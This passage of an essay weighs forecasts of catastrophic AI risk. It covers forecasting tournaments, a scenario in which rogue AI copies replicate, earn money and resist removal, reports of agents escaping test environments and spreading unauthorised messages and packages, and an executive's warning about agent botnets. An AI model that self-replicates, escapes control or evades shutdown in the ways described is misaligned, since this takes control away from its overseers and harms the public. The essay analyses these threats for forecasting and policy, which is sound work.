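Neither side had persuaded the other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the increased attention politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than the sceptics' arguments.

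The definition also excludes much of what people fear. If an AI permanently took control from humanity but kept several million people alive and ran a booming economy, the answer to the main question would still be no.

### The questions that might divide them

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked the participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. A good crux also has to be uncertain. In the researchers' example of an informative crux, a concerned participant starts at 25%, and some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 25%, because otherwise the participant should change the starting estimate now.

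One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said they distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned side would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without one. The experiments up to December 2026 demonstrate parts of this ability but not all of it in one system, so the question remains open.

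Yet even this crux would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Many forecasts of disaster centre on an AI that can copy itself and survive, but the two sides disagreed mostly about how soon AI would be far beyond people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

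Other popular topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in most of its abilities, would not have changed people's views much. Many of the questions that mattered to one side would not have swayed the other. The concerned side mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to see whether lethal new technologies appeared and whether AI systems sought power in harmful ways. Both sides also said they would learn a lot from seeing people they respected change their minds, which is reasonable but could keep a whole group wrong for a long time.

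### Slow change or fast

The two sides gave much closer forecasts when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery. The medians were 30% and 40%. The concerned participants expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The answers show that the sceptics were not simply confident that AI is harmless, and one of them called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". The participants admitted that nobody can forecast a thousand years ahead with any precision.

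The most revealing disagreement is about how soon very capable AI would become the main force in the world. Both sides thought such AI would almost certainly exist by 2100, but the concerned side expected it to reach that point by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people even if AI could do most mental work.

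Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that this difference was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. Another replied that this doesn't make the theory any more likely to be true. He thought that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it.

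### Whose record deserves trust?

The last point depends on whether those records are good on AI. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

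Todd included his own mistakes, such as his 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. The largest miss was on famous open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving one, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that only months earlier, top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize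 problem that year.

These errors are less independent than they look, because all the tests measure the same few models. When those models improve faster than expected, forecasts for every test are too low. Todd attributes many of his misses to one mistaken expectation, that progress would slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace. Most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on employment or economic growth so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a different survey and found the median forecasts mostly close, including 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, when the true score was 40.7%. The one bad miss was on Cybench, a set of challenges in hacking, which is one of the abilities a spreading AI would need most. AI scored 20 percentage points higher on it than forecast.

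Forecasters who expected rapid AI progress were not always right either. Measurable progress up to July 2026 was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

A more systematic check became possible by mid-2025, when 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. FRI scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about AI's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning or its performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these four, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

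Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. For example, experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, and AI was the case where high expectations proved more accurate.

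FRI also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so readers can't settle the argument by following the best short-range forecasters.

### What the errors about progress imply

Forecasters who underrated AI progress may also have underrated the danger, and the tournament gives a rough idea of how much. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, while the median expert put it at 2%, almost nine times as high. FRI then asked both groups to assume that AGI arrives by 2070.

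| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure relative to superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 times |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 times |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 times |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples when they assume that AGI arrives early, so their expectation of slow progress did lower it. The estimate then triples when AGI is given another century to have its effects. Both steps narrow the gap, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about speed, as it was between the sceptics and the concerned participants. If superforecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress in general, and not only on test scores, they should probably raise their estimates several times over. Their estimates would still be only a few per cent,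 far below the concerned participants' 20%. These ratios are rough because only about 23 experts answered the follow-up questions and the definition of extinction varied slightly.

There is a good case against applying the lesson to forecasts of catastrophe. Predicting a test score mostly requires judging how long a trend will continue, while predicting a catastrophe requires judging what an AI would try to do, how hard it would be to stop and how governments would react. A forecaster can be good at one and bad at the other. Assuming that little will change leads to poor forecasts of AI benchmarks but often works for disasters, because most possible disasters never happen. In the tournament, a simple rule that predicted no change beat the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

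A good record of forecasting AI progress may not be enough reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk. By Todd's count, the leaders of AI companies came closest on the pace of progress, but few people would conclude that they are the best judges of whether their own products are dangerous. They have inside knowledge of what their models will soon be able to do, but also a financial interest in what the public believes about the risk. There is a similar but milder problem with experts on AI risk, because people who already think the danger is high are more likely to make a career of studying it.

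Forecasting skill may not carry over even to slightly different types of question. Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But when FRI tested such systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, the systems did significantly worse. Most estimates of AI risk are also conditional, since they assume an AI that does not exist yet.

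I think forecasters' records should count for the part of the forecast they test. People who expected rapid progress have earned more trust about when very capable AI will arrive, and a superforecaster's estimate that assumes a late arrival deserves less weight than it did in 2022. Nobody has a record on the later steps, from a capable AI to one that escapes and does lasting damage. In 2030 many more of the tournament's questions will have answers, including whether Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that would again count against the superforecasters' forecasts of progress, but it would not test anyone's forecasts of the later steps.

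## How have dated forecasts of spreading AI fared?

Few forecasts of AI escaping and spreading have dates near enough to check. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* forecast that about 100,000 rogue AIs would be running by November 2026. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. A month later, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at his company, predicted what small models would be able to do by the end of December. By early December, only the date in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* had passed.

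### A hundred thousand rogue AIs by November

The scenario branches off from *AI 2027* in mid-2026. In early 2026, a company develops the first AI that can copy itself across cloud computers without human help. About six months later, someone openly releases a model capable enough to do this. People then set copies loose, some carelessly and others on purpose, often giving them cryptocurrency to start with.

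The scenario assumes that the copies multiply for several months before governments respond effectively. By then there are too many to remove without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. The number of copies reaches about 100,000 by November 2026 and about a million by the following spring.

| Goal | Share | Number in November 2026 | Typical activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | legal and illegal work, with most of the income spent on more compute |
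| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | propaganda, spying and attacks on infrastructure |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | anything from helping people to spreading a particular message |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | attacks on power grids, ports and water plants, most of which fail |

The money-makers dominate because people help them get started and because they spend their earnings on making more copies of themselves. The destructive group stays small because governments hunt it first. Many money-makers still send part of their income to whoever launched them.

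The growth rate is not absurd. A population that started with one copy at the beginning of July would have to double about every nine days to reach 100,000 by the end of November. If different people launched 1,000 copies at the start, doubling every 23 days would be enough.

### What came close

The scenario was roughly right about open-weight models. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 on June 13, 2026, and Lambert (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that it had crossed a threshold he had been watching for. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two other open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work. The ability to do such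 work matters in the scenario because most of its rogue AIs have to earn money to keep running.

GLM-5.2 also spread across a small network in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, but those machines required no login and the researchers supplied all the hardware. In the scenario, the model must also find and pay for (or steal) its own compute and avoid removal, and nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 can do this.

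Agents also broke out of test environments, notably in the attack on Hugging Face. In one respect this put events ahead of the scenario, in which no AI carries out a planned escape from its own company until October 2027. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that researchers found at least ten websites, besides the German wiki, that OpenAI agents had used for unauthorised messages. The researchers also linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code. According to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), RubyGems had not confirmed that link by mid-September. As far as anyone has reported, the agents spread messages and code, not working copies of their models.

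Criminals and governments did start using AI agents, as predicted in the scenario. Sabin reports that Google and Anthropic described state-backed and profit-seeking hackers using swarms of agents to automate their attacks. Some switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. But these hackers were using agents as tools, and most have a good reason to keep control of them, because a thief who loses control of an agent may also lose the money. The main reason to give up control is that the police could seize whatever the thief uses to direct the agent.

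### What has not been seen

There is no publicly known population of rogue AIs. In October, when tens of thousands would have been at large under the scenario, Zhou and Freeman wrote that a full rogue replicator did not yet exist.

A few copies could be running unnoticed, but 100,000 would be hard to miss. If 50 agents could share 13 chips, as in the earlier example, 100,000 would need 26,000 chips, which would cost about $456 million a year to rent. The rogue AIs are also noticed in the scenario itself. In its version of 2026, governments set up teams to track them, the public briefly panics, and by November the world has begun to feel the consequences.

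The forecast's main number was therefore wrong, but it is less clear which assumption was at fault. If GLM-5.2 was capable enough to start an outbreak, the almost six months without one are evidence against the idea that rogue AIs would multiply soon after such a release. Suppose a believer had given an outbreak within that time a 60% chance, and a sceptic 5%. The absence of an outbreak is then about 2.4 times as likely on the sceptic's view, and someone who had been evenly split between the two views would now give the believer's about 30%. But if GLM-5.2 was not capable enough, the idea remains untested, and the scenario may only have been too early.

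Slow progress inside AI companies does not seem to explain why the scenario's forecast of spreading AI was wrong. In its version of mid-2026, experts reassure the public that even the companies' internal models speed up research only marginally. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, although its range extended down to almost no acceleration. If the central estimate is right, the scenario expected AI to spread too soon even though it underestimated the leading models.

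### Amodei's warning about the internet

Amodei argued that the AI industry should slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026. Franzen quotes his worry that within six months to a year, a swarm of agents might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage could be greater later if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

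He based this forecast on accelerating AI progress and on the Hugging Face attack, whose agents he called a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared a more capable version of that swarm. Anthropic's incidents that summer add little support for the forecast. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left their test environment connected.

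The damage estimate is very large compared with past cyberattacks. NotPetya, the costliest worm discussed earlier, did roughly $10 billion of damage, so even $200 billion would be about 20 times as much. It would also be twice the $100 billion threshold for the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller AI disaster. Amodei said the ability to do this much damage might exist within a year, not that someone would use it. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics about how the attack would unfold.

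### How security specialists responded

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet is made up of many separate networks running different technologies, so there is no single system to capture. She thought it more useful to ask "what 'take over' means operationally".

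Existing botnets fall far short of the literal meaning. DoNews reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department and its German and Canadian counterparts acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Their operators had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks and rented out the devices to other criminals. Even on a deliberately low estimate of three billion devices online, those botnets would have held about one in a thousand.

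A swarm could do great harm without controlling most devices, though. "Taking over" could mean being able to take any chosen service offline, or holding ten million devices for a month while governments and companies tried to remove it. Both would be much easier than controlling everything, and each would need its own probability estimate. Without knowing which meaning Amodei intended, a reader can't tell whether Dhamani disagrees with him about the danger or only about the word "entire".

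Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He said people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to explain how the concept would become reality. The Hugging Face attack was indeed several steps short of a persistent botnet. Those agents attacked one company while OpenAI's safety filters were switched off, and their models ran on hardware OpenAI controlled. To become what Amodei described, a swarm would have to keep its models running after the developer tried to stop them, break into many different kinds of device, and keep control of those devices once defenders knew about the attack.

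The post *dario, please!* (2026) on the security blog POP RDI; RET; went further and called the forecast "structurally impossible". That may be right if "the entire internet" means every network, but it doesn't rule out the lesser takeovers.

Two other specialists said a swarm could do great harm without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. They would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The NotPetya attackers first got into many companies in a similar way, through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good enough decisions at machine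 speed could cause serious disruption.

Madduluri and Nelson make large losses more believable, but they don't make it more believable that the botnet would persist. Companies can stop using a program once they find out it is compromised, even if the damage is already done.

How long a botnet could last depends partly on where the swarm's models run. A swarm could send orders to hijacked devices from a data centre, so it wouldn't have to fit a large model onto a router. But defenders could then try to shut down the models in the data centre or cut the devices off from them, as they cut off Conficker's operators. If the models ran on the hijacked devices, there would be no centre to attack, but two million TV boxes would supply only about as much compute as 40 high-end chips. With the hardware of 2026, it would be hard for a swarm to be both very capable and very difficult to remove.

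### How to judge the warning in 2027

Amodei's window runs from March 12 to September 12, 2027, so nobody could have judged his forecast by December 2026. Even after September 2027, the lack of a giant botnet would not prove him wrong, because he predicted that agents would be able to create one. They might never try, or their developers might stop them.

It would be strong evidence for his view if agents in a realistic test took over most of the machines on a large, varied and actively defended network, kept their own models running, and stayed in control for weeks despite efforts to remove them. A real botnet that did the same would be even stronger evidence. If the best models of summer 2027 failed such a test badly, even with their safeguards off and plenty of compute, that would be evidence against his view. A criminal attack that used AI to do $20 billion of damage through one software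 company would fit what Madduluri and Nelson said, but would provide little evidence about whether a swarm could take over the internet.

The warning could also help prevent what it predicts. Franzen reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to the company, as Anthropic had. If companies slowed down and no such swarm existed by September 2027, Amodei's supporters could credit the slowdown, while his critics could say the danger never existed. Amodei also gave no probability, and "could be capable" fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% chance, so nobody will be able to say how right or wrong he was.

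### Small models by the end of the year

Zhou and Freeman made a much narrower forecast on October 12. They wrote that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate by the end of 2026. GLM-5.2, a considerably larger model, had come out in June, so small models would have to catch up within about six and a half months of its release.

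According to Nolan, the researchers used the past rate of improvement in small, freely available models to estimate when one would reach GLM-5.2's level. A simple version of the method, with invented numbers, shows how much the date depends on that rate. Suppose the best small model could do 40% of a set of replication tasks in January and 64% in September, a gain of three percentage points a month. If GLM-5.2 could do 70%, a small model would catch up in November. But if the true rate were only 1.5 points a month, it would catch up in January, after the deadline.

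Progress on separate steps can also be misleading about progress on the whole job. A model has to complete every step in turn, so its success rate on the whole job may stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. In October, small models could do many of the steps but not yet the whole job.

*Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) made the forecast sound bolder than it was. According to its subheading, the researchers thought self-spreading AI "could arrive this year". Zhou and Freeman had forecast only the match with GLM-5.2 for 2026. They said that small AIs able to replicate with their own weights "may be possible soon after", but gave no date.

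The forecast also doesn't cover the leading models. One expert quoted by Live Science said it was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate itself, because that would take too many resources. This could be true even if a small model matched GLM-5.2 the next day.

By early December, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer small models. This is very little evidence either way, since a suitable model could already exist untested. Even a model that succeeded in a repeat would face defences that the experiment left out. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could notice large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and could quarantine the infected ones.

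### A version that could be resolved

Many forecasts of spreading AI would be impossible to score even with a date attached. For example, *the next ecology*, a forum post about self-replicating AI, reports that the forecasting service FutureSearch suggested such AI was plausibly a threat by late 2027. Whatever happens by then, people could still disagree about whether it was "plausibly a threat".

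Zhou and Freeman's forecast is the easiest of the three to turn into a proper question, because it comes with an experiment that other people could repeat:

> Will an open-weight model with at most 30 billion total parameters, released by December 31, 2026, spread to all eight machines in at least 14 of 20 trials of Zhou and Freeman's experiment? To count, the results must be published by Anthropic, METR or the UK AI Security Institute by June 30, 2027.

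The original experiment had only five trials, and GLM-5.2 reached every machine in four of them. Five trials are too few for a fair threshold. A model with a true success rate of 50% has a 19% chance of succeeding in at least four of five trials, and if researchers tested twenty such models, at least one would almost certainly pass by luck. Requiring 14 successes in 20 trials cuts each such model's chance of passing to about 6%, while a model with a true success rate of 80% would still pass 91% of the time.

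The question has two dates because testing takes time. A model released on December 30 should count, even if nobody publishes a result until spring. If none of the three organisations runs the experiment on a suitable model by the end of June, the question should be cancelled instead of resolving as "no". Otherwise, forecasters would be predicting whether anyone runs the test. Testers should use the original software and instructions, since better software might help an older model pass.

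A "yes" would show that small models had caught up on this experiment, in which the target machines had no logins and the controlling model ran elsewhere. A companion question closer to what people fear could require the small model to break into each machine through a known flaw, install itself instead of another model, and direct the next attack from there. Someone might reasonably give the original question a 60% chance and this one 5%. The gap would show how much difficulty that person expects from the steps the experiment left out.

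## How should this risk be weighed against risks that can be measured?

Governments and companies have to divide money and attention between a risk nobody can reliably estimate and harms that are already measured. The usual tool is expected value, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a rogue AI kills a billion people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. By this measure, road crashes, which kill about 1.2 million people a year, would be about twelve times as bad.

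If the chance may be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, however, the expected toll ranges from 1,000 to 10 million deaths a year. Averaging doesn't remove the problem. Someone who considers 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 equally likely gets an average of about 3.4 million expected deaths a year, but 99% of that comes from the 1 in 100 chance.

Some decisions don't need an exact probability. Suppose a programme that costs $1 billion a year would reduce the risk by a hundredth of its current level. US regulators generally consider it worth spending about $13 million to prevent one death. By that standard, the programme is worthwhile if the yearly risk is above about 1 in 130,000. An official who can't decide whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 can still approve the programme, because both are above that threshold.

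But the "hundredth" is also a guess, and the programme might increase the risk. Keeping a powerful model from the public could hinder criminals, but it could also deprive hospitals of a tool for finding flaws in their systems. If the programme is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by a hundredth, its expected benefit is zero, however large the risk is.

### Pascal's mugging

Maximizing expected value can also lead to absurd choices when the stakes are enormous. In Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which develops an idea of Yudkowsky's, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a much larger reward the next day. However small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If Pascal says one in a quadrillion, the mugger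 can offer a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life, for an expected gain of 1,000 days. Almost everyone thinks Pascal should keep his wallet, but philosophers disagree about why.

Some sceptics think warnings about rogue AI work the same way, by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge harm. Many who take the warnings seriously reply that the probabilities are not tiny. Survey medians for an AI catastrophe this century mostly run from a few tenths of a per cent to 10% or more. By comparison, fires strike about one American home in 400 each year, and people insure against them. The harm also has a limit, because an AI can't kill more than the roughly eight billion people alive. If the chance of that were one in a quadrillion, the expected toll would be 0.000008 deaths, too small to require any sacrifice to prevent it.

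That limit disappears if the calculation includes people who might be born later. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom assumed that Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. On this view, almost any project that might conceivably reduce the risk of extinction should take priority over one that will certainly save thousands of people. This is close to the reasoning that the mugger wants Pascal to accept.

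The objection is also stronger against a single project than against the whole effort. A donor who puts the overall risk at 5% may still be funding research with only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Defenders of such funding compare it to voting, where one ballot almost never decides the result but many together do. The comparison works only if there is good reason to think that many such projects together would substantially reduce the risk.

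### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similarly extreme conclusion about climate change in 2009. His argument concerns risks with fat tails, where the probability of a harm falls only slowly as the harm gets larger. The table compares two invented risks, one with a fat tail and one with a thin tail. In both, an event that kills 10,000 people has a 1% chance each year. An event ten times as deadly is a fifth as likely with the fat tail and a twentieth as likely with the thin tail.

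| Deaths | Yearly chance, fat tail | Expected deaths | Yearly chance, thin tail | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2,500 | 400 | 1 in 40,000 | 25 |
| 10 million | 1 in 12,500 | 800 | 1 in 800,000 | 13 |
| 100 million | 1 in 62,500 | 1,600 | 1 in 16 million | 6 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 312,500 | 3,200 | 1 in 320 million | 3 |
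| Total | | 6,300 | | about 197 |

With the fat tail, half of the expected deaths come from an event that would happen about once in 300,000 years, while with the thin tail, half come from the smallest event. Fifty years of records would probably look the same in both cases, with perhaps one event that killed 10,000 people and nothing worse.

Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that if the tail is fat enough, and if losing the last of what people have to live on is infinitely bad, then the expected loss is infinite. This would imply that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the result needs both assumptions, and that people don't behave as if ruin were infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of it for everyday benefits. Robert Pindyck showed that once the possible loss has a limit, a fat tail doesn't always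 justify spending more than a thin one. A society facing several possible catastrophes also can't give up almost everything to prevent each one.

These objections refute the infinite result, but a record of small AI incidents is still a poor guide to the expected harm if most of that harm would come from an event much larger than any on record. Whether AI risk has a fat tail depends partly on whether an AI that could cause a small disaster could easily cause a large one. Self-replication is one reason to think it could, because if defenders fail to stop the copying early, the number of copies can grow a thousandfold without the AI becoming any more capable.

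### What precaution costs

Many environmental treaties follow some version of the precautionary principle. Governments adopted one version at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, because precautions carry risks too. Germany, for example, closed many of its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In 2019, three economists estimated that the resulting switch, mostly to coal, was killing about 1,100 people a year through air pollution. Precautions against AI could also lead to deaths by delaying medical treatments that AI would have helped to develop. Those deaths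 would be just as hard to count as the deaths the precautions prevented, because nobody would know which patients the delayed treatments would have saved.

### Putting irreversible loss first

People usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes, compensating the victims and changing the rules. Those most concerned about irreversible loss point out that this method fails if a single mistake is permanent. A government can lift a delay later, but it may be unable to reverse a decision to go ahead. Publishing a model's weights is a small example, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

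In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already poses risks today. In his view, anyone who wants to set a catastrophe aside has to show that it is very improbable, not just call it unproven.

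The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a security priority. Some people in the industry want to go further. According to The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026), more than 1,300 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, from engineers to executives, signed an open letter in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI.

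The argument is a strong reason to investigate and prepare, but a weaker reason to adopt any particular restriction, because restrictions can also be hard to reverse. A government that gains the power to decide who may train or publish AI models might keep that power even if the danger turns out to be small.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should stop trying to base AI policy on the probability of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that a well-grounded probability needs either a record of similar events, like the one car insurers have, or a precise model, like the mathematics of poker. Forecasters have neither for an AI catastrophe, and the effects of each policy are also very uncertain.

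Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level may be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative too. They expect companies to test an AI on less important work before trusting it with serious decisions, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would not get past testing.

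They also object on principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore reject nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open-weight models. It would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread, and it would leave many organisations dependent on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then expose every organisation that uses it, much as a single flaw in Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s.

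Some researchers favour resilience, the capacity to limit damage whatever causes it. A company can't reliably stop its model from helping to write fraudulent emails, because the model can't tell whether a persuasive message is for marketing or for fraud. Email filters and better-protected accounts defend against such messages whether they come from a person or a rogue AI.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan apply this to hacking. Early internet worms gave attackers such an advantage over defenders that teenagers could bring down leading websites. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and distributing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at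 real risk this time.

Their case has some gaps. They expect companies to catch dangerous behaviour before trusting a system with anything important, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The asteroid comparison also supports more concern than they suggest. Astronomers responded to a 2% chance by pointing telescopes at YR4, and they could measure its path years before it would have arrived. AI research, by contrast, may not settle the question before such systems exist.

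*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the original paper's policies may be right for the opposite reason, because defenders need AI more urgently if it is unusually dangerous.

A policy can imply a judgment about this risk even when nobody estimates its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend that governments cautiously promote open-weight models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government that follows their advice is acting as if that danger is fairly small.

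### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but object to the attention that hypothetical disasters receive. Their strongest argument is that a legislature can pass only so many laws in a session, so if it spends a year on rogue AI, it may do little that year about biased hiring software, fake pornographic images or fraud. These harms already have identifiable victims. The critics also suspect the motives of AI companies. An opinion piece in Undark argues that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the harm its products already do.

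Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

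Headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such effect in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Those participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

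This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't make people worry less about other problems, at least for a few minutes. But the distraction argument is mainly about politicians, journalists and research funders, who have to choose what to work on. A minister who is equally worried about two problems may still have enough staff to work on only one. The experiments did not measure how people in these jobs spend their time or money.

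OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from securing the company's research after the Hugging Face attack, which weakens the charge that companies give up nothing when they warn about AI. OpenAI's largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold in mid-August, and monitoring agents took about 20% as much computing power as running them. However, OpenAI took these measures after a real break-in, so they don't show that a company would do as much to prevent a disaster that nobody has seen.

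Present harms are easier to count, but the counts are only a partial measure of the harm AI does. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen roughly eightfold or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure doesn't separate those from the rest. It also doesn't measure losses, since a report may concern a handful of records or a million. Someone comparing this harm with rogue AI would still have to estimate how much of it was due to AI and how much damage it did.

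### Thresholds instead of probabilities

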